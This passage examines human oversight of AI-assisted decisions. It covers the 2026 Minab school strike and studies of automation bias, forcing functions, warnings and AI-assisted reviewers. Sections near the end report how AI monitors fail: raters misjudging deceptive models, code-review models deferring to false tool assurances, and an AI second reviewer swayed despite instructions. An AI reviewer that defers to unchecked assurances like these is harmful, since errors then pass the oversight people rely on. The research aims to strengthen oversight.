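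In CHARMED, the second doctor heard the first doctor's account of the case, much as the second nurse in a primed check hears the first nurse's answer. The discussion may have helped because the first doctor had to explain her reasoning, which can expose a gap in it. A nurse who asks a colleague to confirm a dose states the answer and may not explain how she got it. But the trial compared these discussions with ordinary care, where a patient often has only one doctor, so it does not show whether the second doctor would have caught more errors by examining the patient before hearing the first doctor's opinion.

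Sharing facts about a case can raise accuracy too. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment did better when they saw the patient's clinical history, so withholding everything an earlier stage has learned would be a mistake. Dror and colleagues recommend passing on only the information the next stage needs. A bite-mark examiner may need to know how old the wound is, but does not need the DNA result. The detective and the jury need both, because their job is to combine the evidence.

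## The Minab school strike of February 2026

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Teachers had just phoned parents to collect their children. The building had once belonged to the naval base next to it. US officials have told several news organisations that American forces probably hit the school because their records still listed it as part of the base, which would mean that the strike began with a premise error.

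The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. President Trump said in June, "I don't think it was us" (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). A UN fact-finding mission concluded that an American strike hit the school with two cruise missiles, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime (EconoTimes, 2026, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*).

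The US military's inquiry into the strike remains secret. Cohen reported for CNN, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that an officer from outside US Central Command (CENTCOM), which directs the war, submitted findings in April. In July, 25 Democratic senators demanded to see them (U.S. Senate, 2026). The Pentagon had still not released them in late November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Most of the public evidence therefore comes from officials who spoke to journalists anonymously, and the inquiry's report could contradict some of it.

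The number of deaths is also disputed. Airwars (2026), a London group that records civilian casualties, has identified 157 of the dead by name.

| Who gave the figure | Killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Airwars, October | At least 157 | 123 |
| UN mission, reported by EconoTimes | 157 | 123 |
| Minab's prosecutor in April, quoted by Airwars | 156, including a fetus | 120 students |
| Iranian state media, quoted by Cohen | 182 | 168 |
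| Iranian officials, quoted by Stewart and Ali | More than 175 | Not given |
| U.S. Senate letter in July, citing reports | At least 175 | About 120 |

Some reports give 168 as the number of children killed, and others give it as the total number of deaths. After an investigation, the prosecutor lowered the total from 168 to 156, which is close to the number of people Airwars has named. The lower counts are therefore probably more reliable.

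### From naval building to approved target

Satellite images from 2013 show the school building and the base as one compound. Images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Information about the school was also publicly available. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes its website, and Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, notes that the school appeared in Iranian business listings.

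The base itself stayed in use. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, testified in May that the inquiry was "complex" because the school stood on an active cruise missile base. An analyst who checked whether the whole site was military would have found good evidence that it was. The false premise was about one building at the edge of a real target, so looking for signs of military activity at the site would not have exposed it.

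The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies the US military with data on foreign forces, still labelled the building a military target. CENTCOM used this outdated data to create the strike coordinates, according to officials cited in a New York Times report that The Jerusalem Post summarised. Labels can easily remain in place after they are out of date. In Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, a former senior defence official explains that specialists designate targets years in advance, with several layers of oversight, but that a listed target might not be reviewed again until commanders consider a strike.

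In 2019, one analyst recorded in a digital intelligence tool that the naval building seemed to have become a school. That tool was not connected to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation described in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Staff reviewed the site several more times without updating the database. A US official told the Associated Press that the people who prepared the targets did not know the building was a school.

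The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. In 2020, the US Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies.

The age of the satellite images does not fully explain the mistake. The New York Times reported that the images were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019. By then the fence had been standing for around three years, and the analyst had recognised the school that same year. The images may well have shown enough to correct the label if someone had checked it against them.

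In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) asked why the department ignored the analyst's concerns and kept revalidating the school as a target. But according to the Los Angeles Times, the analyst's note never reached commanders. Dismissing the note and never seeing it are different mistakes, and connecting the databases would prevent only the second.

Three sources told CNN that the databases carried a more general warning that intelligence about possible Iranian targets was severely out of date. They said senior commanders bypassed these alerts and approved the strikes, and two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency". Harici, a Turkish news site, reported that both MIDB and MARS marked the information as needing an update before use.

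An alert about old data is useful even though it doesn't identify which building has become a school. If 1% of the buildings on a target list changed their use each year, about 68 labels on a list of 1,000 would be wrong after seven years, and reviewers could find them only by checking the buildings again.

CENTCOM staff would normally look over each planned target in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Albergotti's sources said that a reviewer who saw an anomaly could request a pixel-by-pixel software comparison of old and new satellite images, but they did not know whether anyone had done so at Minab. Military lawyers also examine the target list. A lawyer who read that the building was a naval facility could correctly conclude that the law allowed an attack on it.

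US doctrine offers a further, optional step called target vetting, in which staff check whether the underlying intelligence is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether CENTCOM did it. Commanders approved the target, and American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 sites within 24 hours.

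### Two accounts of AI's part

Critics quickly blamed AI, because the US military had planned the campaign with the Maven Smart System. This Palantir software combines satellite images, radar and intelligence reports, and can suggest targets and weapons. It also uses language models, including Anthropic's Claude.

Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, rejected this explanation in March. They blamed the people who gather intelligence and build target lists. They said these analysts had missed small changes in satellite images, and had either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make the same error, since even an internet search could have found the school.

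Bloomberg published a different account in September, which EconoTimes summarises. People involved in the military inquiry told Bloomberg that Maven had included the school among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. They also said some CENTCOM staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack.

Both accounts start from a false record that people had failed to correct, but they differ over what the software did with it. Albergotti wrote that the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, rather than fixed sites already on a list. But Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets. Bloomberg's sources probably give the more reliable account of Maven's role, because they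 spoke six months later and had taken part in the inquiry.

Even so, "recommended" could mean either that Maven picked out the building from its own analysis or that it gave a high priority to a site people had listed years before. If the compound was already on CENTCOM's list, as Albergotti's sources thought likely, Maven probably did the latter.

Albergotti's point about the internet search concerns what an AI system could have done. If Maven took the building's use from the official database, it had no more indication than a human planner that the entry might be wrong. Claude's role is even less clear. The Decoder reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, whereas Albergotti describes it as scanning and summarising documents. Neither account establishes what, if anything, Claude did with the Minab site.

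David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. Even if he is right, that does not show that the person examined the evidence before approving a recommendation.

### Which explanations the evidence supports

The evidence for an inherited premise is strong. A label that was probably once correct passed from the DIA's data to CENTCOM's coordinates and, according to Bloomberg's sources, also to Maven's recommendations. Staff reviewed the site repeatedly without changing the label, and the people preparing the targets did not know about the school. Several outlets with different sources agree on most of this. If the planners, the software and the final reviewers all relied on the same label, their mistake was a common-cause error.

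The bypassed warnings complicate this explanation. Ruth Novak's caseworker had no sign that the payroll entry was doubtful, but if CNN's sources are right, the commanders approved the strike knowing that their data was old and that they had been told to check it. Minab also differs in this way from the intelligence on Iraq, in which the uncertainty disappeared as analysts built one judgement on another.

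The case for automation bias is weaker. To show it, investigators would need evidence that Maven's recommendation replaced a reviewer's own search for information about the school. They could look at what Maven displayed, which records and images the reviewer opened, and how long the reviewer spent on them. They could also check whether reviewers rejected sites proposed by colleagues more often than sites proposed by Maven. Bloomberg's sources said only that some staff trusted Maven too much, and those staff may not be the people who approved this target.

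A reviewer who distrusted Maven could still have approved the school as a target. If she had opened the target record to check, she would have found the same military label. To catch the error, she would have needed a recent satellite image or the school's website, and looking for either takes time.

Maven may have reduced the time reviewers had for each target without biasing them. According to Bloomberg, it cut work on proposed target lists from hours to minutes. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that operators had very little time to review each target. If an AI system lets planners propose 1,000 targets in a day, the military needs enough reviewers to check all 1,000.

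There is direct evidence of time pressure in the word "expediency" and in The New Arab's report that analysts could not update everything before the strikes began. But some of that pressure was a choice. The senators noted in their letter that the administration had spent weeks planning the war, and if rechecking one target takes two hours, 50 analysts can recheck 1,000 targets in a 40-hour week. The crew of the Vincennes, by contrast, had less than five minutes.

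Staff cuts may have removed another check. Bloomberg reported that specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site, and linked their absence partly to cuts. Wes Bryant, a former branch chief at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told AP that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts there stopped work on updating the list of schools, hospitals and other sites that forces must not strike. He said that people in the Pentagon knew the list was out of date. According to Capitol Releases, the senators who wrote in July also say that Hegseth cut civilian-harm staff at the military's regional and other combatant commands by more than 90%.

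These critics also oppose the cuts for other reasons, and some of the failures came before the cuts, including the analyst's note that went astray in 2019. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades and that he could barely find people for targeting jobs in 2017. He still thought a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

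The 2019 note did not reach the target record because the databases were disconnected. That does not explain why later reviewers missed the school, since they could have found the website and the fence themselves.

More than one of these explanations can be true, and the public record does not show how much each contributed. The table lists the evidence that would help determine this.

| Explanation | Reported so far | Still unknown |
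|---|---|---|
| Inherited premise | Later reviews left the military label in place | Whether those reviewers examined new images or only reread the record |
| Automation bias | Some CENTCOM staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much | What the person who approved this target saw and checked |
| Time pressure | Commanders bypassed warnings for "expediency" | How many targets carried a warning, and how long each review lasted |
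| Staff cuts | Civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site | Whether a full team would have assessed it, and with what evidence |
| Disconnected databases | The analyst's note was in a separate tool | Whether anyone who could change the target record ever read it |

### How CENTCOM changed its reviews

CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. CENTCOM has also added more intelligence from public sources and strengthened the procedure for updating planned targets before a strike.

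These checks are independent only if they use separate evidence. If Maven checks only the official record and reports derived from it, they may all describe the school as a naval building, in which case Maven will find no inconsistency. A recent satellite image or the school's website would provide separate evidence. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that they hoped for automated comparisons with public services such as Google Maps. Such a comparison would have had a good chance of exposing the error at Minab.

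It would be less help with a clinic or shelter that opened last month and has no website. Reviewers might then commit an omission error by taking the absence of a flag as proof that nobody had found civilians there. A flag also helps only if someone acts on it. Commanders reportedly bypassed the earlier alerts, and they could bypass alerts more often if the system raises many more of them, unless CENTCOM requires someone to resolve each one.

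CENTCOM can only find out whether the new checks work by studying later strikes. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards". In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI could speed up such errors if it merely copied existing tasks.

By early July the Pentagon had not asked the DIA for a detailed intelligence review of the Minab strike, although such a review normally follows a notable strike. Cohen's sources said that CENTCOM had restricted the findings from interviews to a handful of officers, although commanders still launching strikes could have used them. A US official replied that the independent inquiry was meant to replace the DIA's review, because the strike needed a thorough investigation by a body independent of CENTCOM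 and the other agencies involved. The official attributed the delay since April to the need to examine failures that went back years.

The new Maven software also cannot correct the military's official databases. If it flags a school and an analyst removes the school from that day's target list, someone must still correct the label in the database. Otherwise the next planner will start from the same false assumption, as planners did after 2019.

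## Which changes to a review help people catch errors

CENTCOM gave its reviewers better software. An institution can also change when a reviewer sees the aid's answer, what she knows about its mistakes, what she is held accountable for and what evidence she receives.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers who record their own judgement first have to look at the evidence before the aid's answer can anchor them. This is an example of what researchers call a cognitive forcing function, a design that stops people from accepting advice straight away. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs online with 199 people, who looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly in 75% of the photographs. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately, with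 an explanation. Others had to choose for themselves first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion or click a button to see it.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, participants rejected its suggestion 36% of the time if they saw it immediately and 52% of the time with a forcing function. But many who rejected the AI's ingredient then picked another wrong one. Participants chose the right ingredient 8% of the time when they saw the suggestion immediately, 27% with a forcing function and 49% when they had no AI.

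Across all the photographs, participants did about equally well with a forcing function (57%) and without one (56%), so their losses when the AI was right apparently offset most of their gains when it was wrong. The three designs also did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that judging first works better than a 30-second wait.

A trial published in November 2026 by Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, gives more reason for doubt. In it, 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from a simulated AI. Half of them saw the AI's answer before they heard each recording. The other half classified each recording first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. The instructions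 gave the AI's accuracy in validation as 96%, but it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten.

In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, the group that judged first caught 52% of the errors and the other group caught 65%. The published averages and spreads imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −2 to 27 points for this 13-point gap, so it could be due to chance. The trial is weak evidence that judging first does harm, but it shows no sign of the benefit the researchers predicted. In the same block, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that the system was failing, and they cannot tell how much this mismatch affected the results.

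The group that judged first gave first answers that were about equally accurate in all four blocks, but their final answers got worse as the AI did, so they often gave up a right answer. This was reasonable given what they had read about the AI. If a physician is right 80% of the time and believes that the AI is right 96% of the time, the odds favour the AI by 6 to 1 whenever they disagree. Judging first gives her an answer to compare with the AI's, but it does not help her decide which to believe.

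The physician could have noticed that the AI had become less reliable by counting how often she disagreed with it. A physician and an AI with those accuracies should disagree on about two recordings in ten if their errors are independent, but on eight if the AI is wrong every time. Yet only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked directly. A hospital that stores first judgements could have a computer count the disagreements and raise an alarm. Schlicker and colleagues similarly suggest that hospitals and developers, who can monitor many cases at once, may be better placed to detect a malfunction than a physician treating patients under time pressure.

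*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people making decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatry, in which three forcing functions also failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. Recording first judgements is still useful because it gives an institution the initial estimate it needs to calculate the weight of advice, but it does not help with a premise error such as the one in Ruth Novak's file.

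### Warning reviewers about the AI's mistakes

Warning reviewers to expect errors is a remedy for complacency because it gives them more reason to look. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested warnings in three experiments. Participants judged whether pictures of invented tissue samples had more dark or light cells. A simulated AI labelled 60 samples and got ten wrong, all with the same mix of cells, such as 40% dark and 60% light.

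| Experiment | What participants read about the AI | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 87% |
| 1 | 80% of its recommendations are correct | 80% |
| 1 | Nothing about its accuracy | 71% |
| 2 (198 people) | AI systems can be biased and make mistakes | 83% |
| 2 | Nothing about mistakes | 70% |
| 3 (243 people) | AI systems can be biased and make mistakes | 68% |
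| 3 | Nothing about mistakes | 65% |

In the third experiment, another group classified the same samples without the AI and got 96% right. The warnings therefore restored only part of the accuracy that people had lost because of the AI's advice.

The results also vary. In the first experiment, the students who read about the 20% error rate did significantly better than the uninformed students only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase. Their results did not differ significantly between the two ways of stating the AI's accuracy. The second and third experiments used the same warning, but it raised the catch rate by 13 points in one and by three in the other, where the difference could be due to chance. Across both experiments, participants followed 24% of the wrong suggestions with the warning and 32% without it.

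Not knowing the error rate was apparently a small part of the problem. In the first experiment, the students who had read nothing about accuracy estimated afterwards that the AI was wrong 22% of the time, close to the true figure of 17%. Knowing which samples it got wrong would have helped them more. Novak's agency could warn caseworkers that the aid cannot detect when a file mixes two people with the same name and date of birth, which would direct them to the addresses and tax numbers. Vicente and Matute did not test such a specific warning.

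In the third experiment, the AI also influenced participants' classifications after the researchers had switched it off. Those who had used it without a warning still made its characteristic mistake 24% of the time, compared with 15% for those who had read the warning and 6% for those who had never had the AI. The difference between the two groups that had used it could be due to chance. A second reviewer who has used the AI before may not be independent of it, even when she works without it.

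### Accountability, bonuses and effort

Holding reviewers accountable gives them a reason to put effort into checking. It had no significant effect on the professional pilots described earlier, perhaps because they already felt responsible for the whole flight, but it did help students. In "Accountability and automation bias" (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some students in a flight simulation that they would have to justify a particular aspect of their performance. Students accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias than students who were not accountable. Accountability for other things, such as speed, did not have this benefit. A manager who counts closed claims holds caseworkers accountable mainly for speed, which may not reduce their automation bias.

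Putting money at stake has had mixed effects. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that participants with AI advice were more accurate when money was at stake, because they overrode the advice more often. In one experiment, participants with no money at stake declined to answer 35% of the time without AI advice but only 1% of the time with it. When money was at stake, participants with advice declined 7% of the time. That is still low, and a reviewer who never concludes that she doesn't know has no reason to ask for more evidence.

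Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop: How Humans Evaluate AI-Generated Suggestions*, found no benefit from a bonus for accuracy. They had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each person saw ten tables, each with a suggested figure, and marked each figure correct or incorrect. Half of them could win £0.75 for being among the most accurate 10%. An average participant could expect to gain less than eight pence, so the experiment is weak evidence about larger rewards.

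The researchers also varied the effort of rejecting a figure. Half the participants only had to mark it as incorrect, while the rest also had to type in the right one. Those who had to type rejected fewer of the wrong figures but also fewer of the correct ones, and their overall accuracy was no worse. The extra work seems to have made people less willing to reject any figure, but no worse at telling right from wrong. Many institutions ask for a written reason only when a reviewer overrides the aid, which probably makes reviewers less willing to override it. Asking for a short reason for approvals as well would even out the effort, although the experiment did not test that.

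The type of error mattered much more than either change. Participants caught 82% of the figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught just 31% of the errors they could recognise only by understanding the rules, such as the requirement that a figure cover the whole company, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen. With these errors, the suggested number can match the table exactly and still be the wrong quantity, so a participant who compares the two will approve it.

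### Explanations that are easy to check

In the experiment with meals, most people who saw an explanation for a wrong suggestion still followed it. *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* argues that people choose whether an explanation is worth the effort of reading. *AI Watchdog* reports that in five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced the acceptance of wrong answers only when checking an answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. Participants had to find the way out of a maze. If an AI highlights its route, a person can check whether the line crosses a wall much faster than she can search a large maze herself.

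An explanation's usefulness depends just as much on what it lets a reviewer check. Novak's caseworker could easily have checked an explanation that Novak's recorded income exceeded her declared income by $2,300, but doing so would have reinforced the mistake. If the screen had instead shown the tax number on the payroll return beside the one on Novak's account, the caseworker could have seen just as quickly that the two didn't match.

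### Planted errors and better reviewers

When an aid rarely fails, reviewers may stop looking for errors, and an institution can counter this by planting some. Airport software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags, then shows the screener whether she spotted them. In a laboratory experiment published in 2005 by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching similar images missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe's group later found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and feedback helped people detect rare ones.

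A small 2008 experiment by Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey is closer to the review of AI recommendations. In it, 24 people managed a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Participants who had seen the aid fail during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, but this was not enough to stop people from following a wrong one. In the emissions experiment, half the participants received three wrong suggestions at the start, which made no difference to how they judged the rest. They apparently received no feedback on those three, so many may not have realised that the AI had been wrong.

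Planted errors also let the agency estimate how many errors reviewers catch, because it knows where they are. If reviewers catch 14 of 20, the estimated catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 48% to 85%. With 70 out of 100, the interval narrows to about 60% to 78%. But the estimate applies only to errors like the planted ones. An agency that plants wrong sums will learn how well its caseworkers check arithmetic. To measure how they handle premise errors, it would have to add a stranger's wages to a test file, have the original payroll return ready for any caseworker who asks for it, and make sure that no letter about the test case is sent.

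Agencies could use such tests to choose reviewers. CU Boulder Today reports that scores on a standard face-recognition test varied widely among nearly 4,000 people. David Dobolyi, who led the research, argues that institutions should measure how good a person is at the task, as they would for an AI model. His study did not measure how many false matches the high scorers catch.

An Australian study by David White and colleagues (2015) provides more direct evidence. Participants looked for a person among candidates that passport software had picked out as similar, and they made errors more than half the time. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, but specially trained facial examiners did better by 20 percentage points. The examiners had been both selected and trained, so the study cannot separate the effects of the two. The results do suggest that testing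 reviewers is a better way to judge their ability than counting their years in the job.

About 1,200 of the participants in the emissions experiment had answered questions about AI a week earlier. Those who were sceptical of AI caught more wrong figures and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct figures. This is only a correlation, and an agency that hired for scepticism might get people who just say they are sceptical. The agency could instead measure each reviewer's catch rate and wrongful override rate by planting errors among ordinary correct cases.

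### AI help for the reviewer

Some institutions give reviewers a second kind of AI help, such as a list of possible answers or a summary of the evidence, so that they can handle cases too long or complex to check alone. The largest test of this, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, including whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe and whether a model was being deceptive. In one arrangement people worked alone, and in another they saw three possible answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model in random order, each with a short rationale. At least three people answered each question under each arrangement, and the study used their most common answer.

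On the questions that Sonnet got wrong by itself, people working alone were right 36.7% of the time, and people with its help only 20.6%. On the questions it got right, its help raised accuracy by 7.3 points. These effects nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy only went from 62.5% to 61.7%. Google's Gemini, which divided each question into parts and filled in those it was confident about, had a similar effect. On the questions it got wrong, its help lowered accuracy from 36.2% to 21.8%, while overall accuracy rose slightly to 64.5%. Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational, so differences between the groups of raters may explain some of the fall in accuracy on questions the models got wrong.

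Seeing alternatives did little to help people notice a wrong answer. On the questions about deception, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another on the list was right, people choosing from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. Gemini's method was supposed to leave the uncertain parts to people, but on a set of questions about world cultures, it filled in 96% of the parts itself, so people who might have contributed their own knowledge mostly reviewed what Gemini had written.

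A study of court work had a better result. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County receives up to 30,000 requests a year in debt cases for default judgment, which is a ruling for the creditor because the defendant has not responded. Staff attorneys have about four minutes to check each request against more than a dozen requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) examined 188 judgments that had been granted and found that the court should have refused 4% and reduced the sum in another 10%.

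They then built an assistant that marks whether a case meets each requirement and quotes the passages supporting its answer. In a randomised experiment, 66 law students each reviewed 12 cases with or without the assistant. It raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut their time per requirement by 26%. Students with the assistant caught 94% of the cases in which the creditor had requested more than its complaint allowed, compared with 61% for students without it, though there were only 18 such cases.

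These two studies conflict less than they seem to. The law students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but they too tended to get slightly fewer of those items right than students who had never seen its advice. The assistant made few mistakes, however. It was right about 93% of the time, averaged over seven requirements, whereas Shi and colleagues deliberately chose questions that AI models find hard, and Sonnet was right on only 65.3%. If *a* is the share of questions that the AI gets right, and its help has the same effects as Sonnet's, then

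change in accuracy (in points) = 7.3*a* − 16.1(1 − *a*)

Accuracy falls by 0.8 points when *a* = 0.653 and rises by 5.7 points when *a* = 0.93, which is close to the law students' gain of 5.3 points. The AI's accuracy could therefore explain most of the difference between the studies, even if its help made people equally bad at correcting its errors in both.

The quotations probably helped as well. The assistant selects passages from the court file, and software confirms that each one appears there before the assistant writes its recommendation. A student can compare a quoted date with the original page in seconds. Errors fell most, by 47% to 62%, on three requirements that involve searching many pages for a particular fact. Sonnet's rationales were arguments, which take longer to check. Shi and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they received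 search results and evidence without the model's verdict. But Worledge and colleagues did not test their assistant without quotations, so the size of this benefit is unknown.

A quotation proves that a document contains a claim, but the claim may be false. If a debt buyer's records name the wrong person, the assistant will quote them accurately and the reviewer will find the quotation in the file. The defendant could correct the record, but defendants respond in only 6% of debt cases in Los Angeles.

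### AI systems as second reviewers

An institution might instead have a second AI system check the first, since a second system can read every case in full. This helps more if the two systems make different mistakes. In the study by Shi and colleagues, the correlation between errors was 0.60 for Sonnet and Gemini, and 0.41 for people and a model. If someone could pick the right answer whenever either source had it, a person and a model together would reach 78% to 79% accuracy, and the two models together would reach 75%.

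AI systems can defer to a tool much as people do. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked language models to find security flaws in computer code and gave them notes from a program that analyses code. Some notes were false. A false assurance reported that a missing safety check was present, sometimes citing a line that contained no such check. A false alarm reported that an existing check was missing. The models could have disproved either kind by reading the code they were given.

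One DeepSeek model detected 75% of the flawed functions with true notes but 64% with false assurances. Four of seven models that the researchers tested later lost between 13 and 19 points. False alarms instead made the DeepSeek model more accurate on safe code (79% instead of 67%), apparently because it looked for the check that the alarm said was missing and found it. The effect of false assurances is a problem for a second reviewer, because the first reviewer's approval is also an assurance and gives the second nothing specific to look for.

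Instructions to treat the notes sceptically did not reliably help. The most promising wording failed when Liu and Gao tried it on new code. They had more success when they had the model check every note in a separate step and then showed it which notes it had refuted. This raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy by 12 points when it was given false assurances, but the gain for a second model was half as large and could be due to chance.

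Instructions also seem to have failed in *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial in which an AI gave clinicians a second opinion. The AI was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering the clinician's assessment, but the transcripts suggested that the assessment influenced it anyway. Withholding the first opinion from the AI is safer than asking the AI to ignore it.

### Checks aimed at the premise

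In 2015, Itiel Dror and colleagues proposed linear sequential unmasking, a procedure for withholding information from forensic examiners. An examiner records the features of the fingerprint from the crime scene before she sees the suspect's print. She may make limited revisions afterwards, but the original record stays on file. The procedure is meant to prevent circular reasoning like that in the Mayfield case, in which the examiner changed his reading of the Madrid print to fit Mayfield's.

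Bradford Ulery and colleagues (2015) had 170 fingerprint examiners mark features before and during a comparison. The examiners added or removed features in 90% of the matches they declared. In the one false match, the examiner had added almost all the matching features during the comparison, so a record of the first reading would have given a supervisor a strong warning. But this was a study of how examiners work, and researchers have barely tested whether the full procedure prevents false matches. In a benefits agency, the procedure would work only if the caseworker examined the original payroll return before seeing the aid's score.

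Intelligence agencies recommend a key assumptions check, in which analysts write down every premise of an assessment and ask why they believe it and what would make it false. This could expose an inherited premise that nobody has stated, but there seems to be no controlled test of whether it does. David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami reported in 2018 on a related technique, in which analysts compare how well the evidence fits several competing hypotheses. Analysts trained to use it were slightly less accurate than colleagues who used no set method. Writing a premise down also does not supply evidence about it. Novak's caseworker might have written "both jobs belong to the claimant" and ticked it, because the file listed both.

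Asking people to check one specific premise has stronger support. In a randomised trial by Jason Adelman and colleagues (2013), about 4,000 hospital staff ordered tests and medicines by computer, sometimes with the wrong patient's record open. A pop-up asking them to confirm the patient's identity lowered the odds of a wrong-patient order by about 16%, and making them type the patient's initials, sex and age lowered the odds by about 40%. The researchers counted orders that someone cancelled within minutes and re-entered for another patient, so they missed mistakes that nobody noticed quickly. Typing in these details also would not expose a merged record, because the caseworker would correctly type Novak's name and age.

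New data from another source can expose a wrong initial assumption, but few researchers have tested whether it helps people who review AI recommendations. The nearest good evidence comes from bar-code scanning in hospitals. A nurse scans the medicine and the patient's wristband, and a computer compares both with the order. Eric Poon and colleagues (2010) observed about 14,000 doses at one hospital and found non-timing errors in 11.5% of doses on wards without scanners and 6.8% on wards with them. They did not assign wards at random, and a scan cannot reveal that a doctor ordered the wrong medicine. But the wristband gives the nurse separate evidence of who the patient is without a phone call.

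When a clerk enters a payroll return, Novak's agency could similarly compare the tax number on the return with the one on the account. That would have stopped the mistake in March, six months before the aid or the caseworker saw the file. The check would fail if the employer had put the wrong tax number on the return.

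## Is human oversight an effective safeguard?

Some changes to a review help people catch more errors, but an institution also needs to know whether the review makes its decisions safer overall. The usual argument that it does has four premises:

1. The AI system will sometimes be wrong.
2. The reviewer can detect its errors.
3. She will act on the errors she detects.
4. Her wrongful overrides will cost less than the errors she catches would have cost.

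If all four are true, review reduces harm.

A reviewer can add little if an AI system makes errors very rarely. If the system is wrong once in 1,000 cases and the reviewer wrongly overrides 1% of its correct recommendations, she creates about ten errors for every one she could catch. Review then makes sense only if the system's errors do far more harm than hers.

Whether a reviewer can detect an error depends on the kind of error. In the emissions experiment, people caught most of the figures with a wrong digit but missed most of those that broke a rule about what to count. Ruth Novak's caseworker could not have found the merged record in the file. To detect an error, a reviewer needs evidence that would look different if the recommendation were wrong, and enough time to examine it.

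People often act on their own judgement. The dermatologists usually kept a correct first answer when a wrong suggestion contradicted it. But although the Polish employment advisers had the right to override the algorithm, some of their managers discouraged them from doing so. A reviewer needs the authority to override in practice, and some useful action she can take.

The premise about wrongful overrides is most likely to hold where people do the task better than the AI. In the meta-analysis of 106 experiments, adding a person made results worse, on average, when the AI alone did better than people alone. Adding a person can still be worthwhile if a missed error does much more harm than a wrongful override.

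A single formula can combine these conditions:

value of review per case = *wcH* − (1 − *w*)*oK* − *R*

Here *w* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the catch rate, *o* the wrongful override rate, *H* the harm from an error that gets through, *K* the harm from a wrongful override and *R* the cost of one review. Suppose 5% of the agency's recommendations are wrong, and each does $3,000 of harm if it gets through. Reviewers wrongly override ten of every 950 correct recommendations, at $500 each, and a review costs $10. Wrongful overrides and staff time then cost $15 a claim, and catching errors saves $150 × *c*, so review is worth doing if reviewers catch more than 10% of the errors. At a catch rate of 60% the agency gains $75 a claim, and at 5% it loses $7.50. An agency that has never measured its catch rate does not know whether review produces a gain or a loss.

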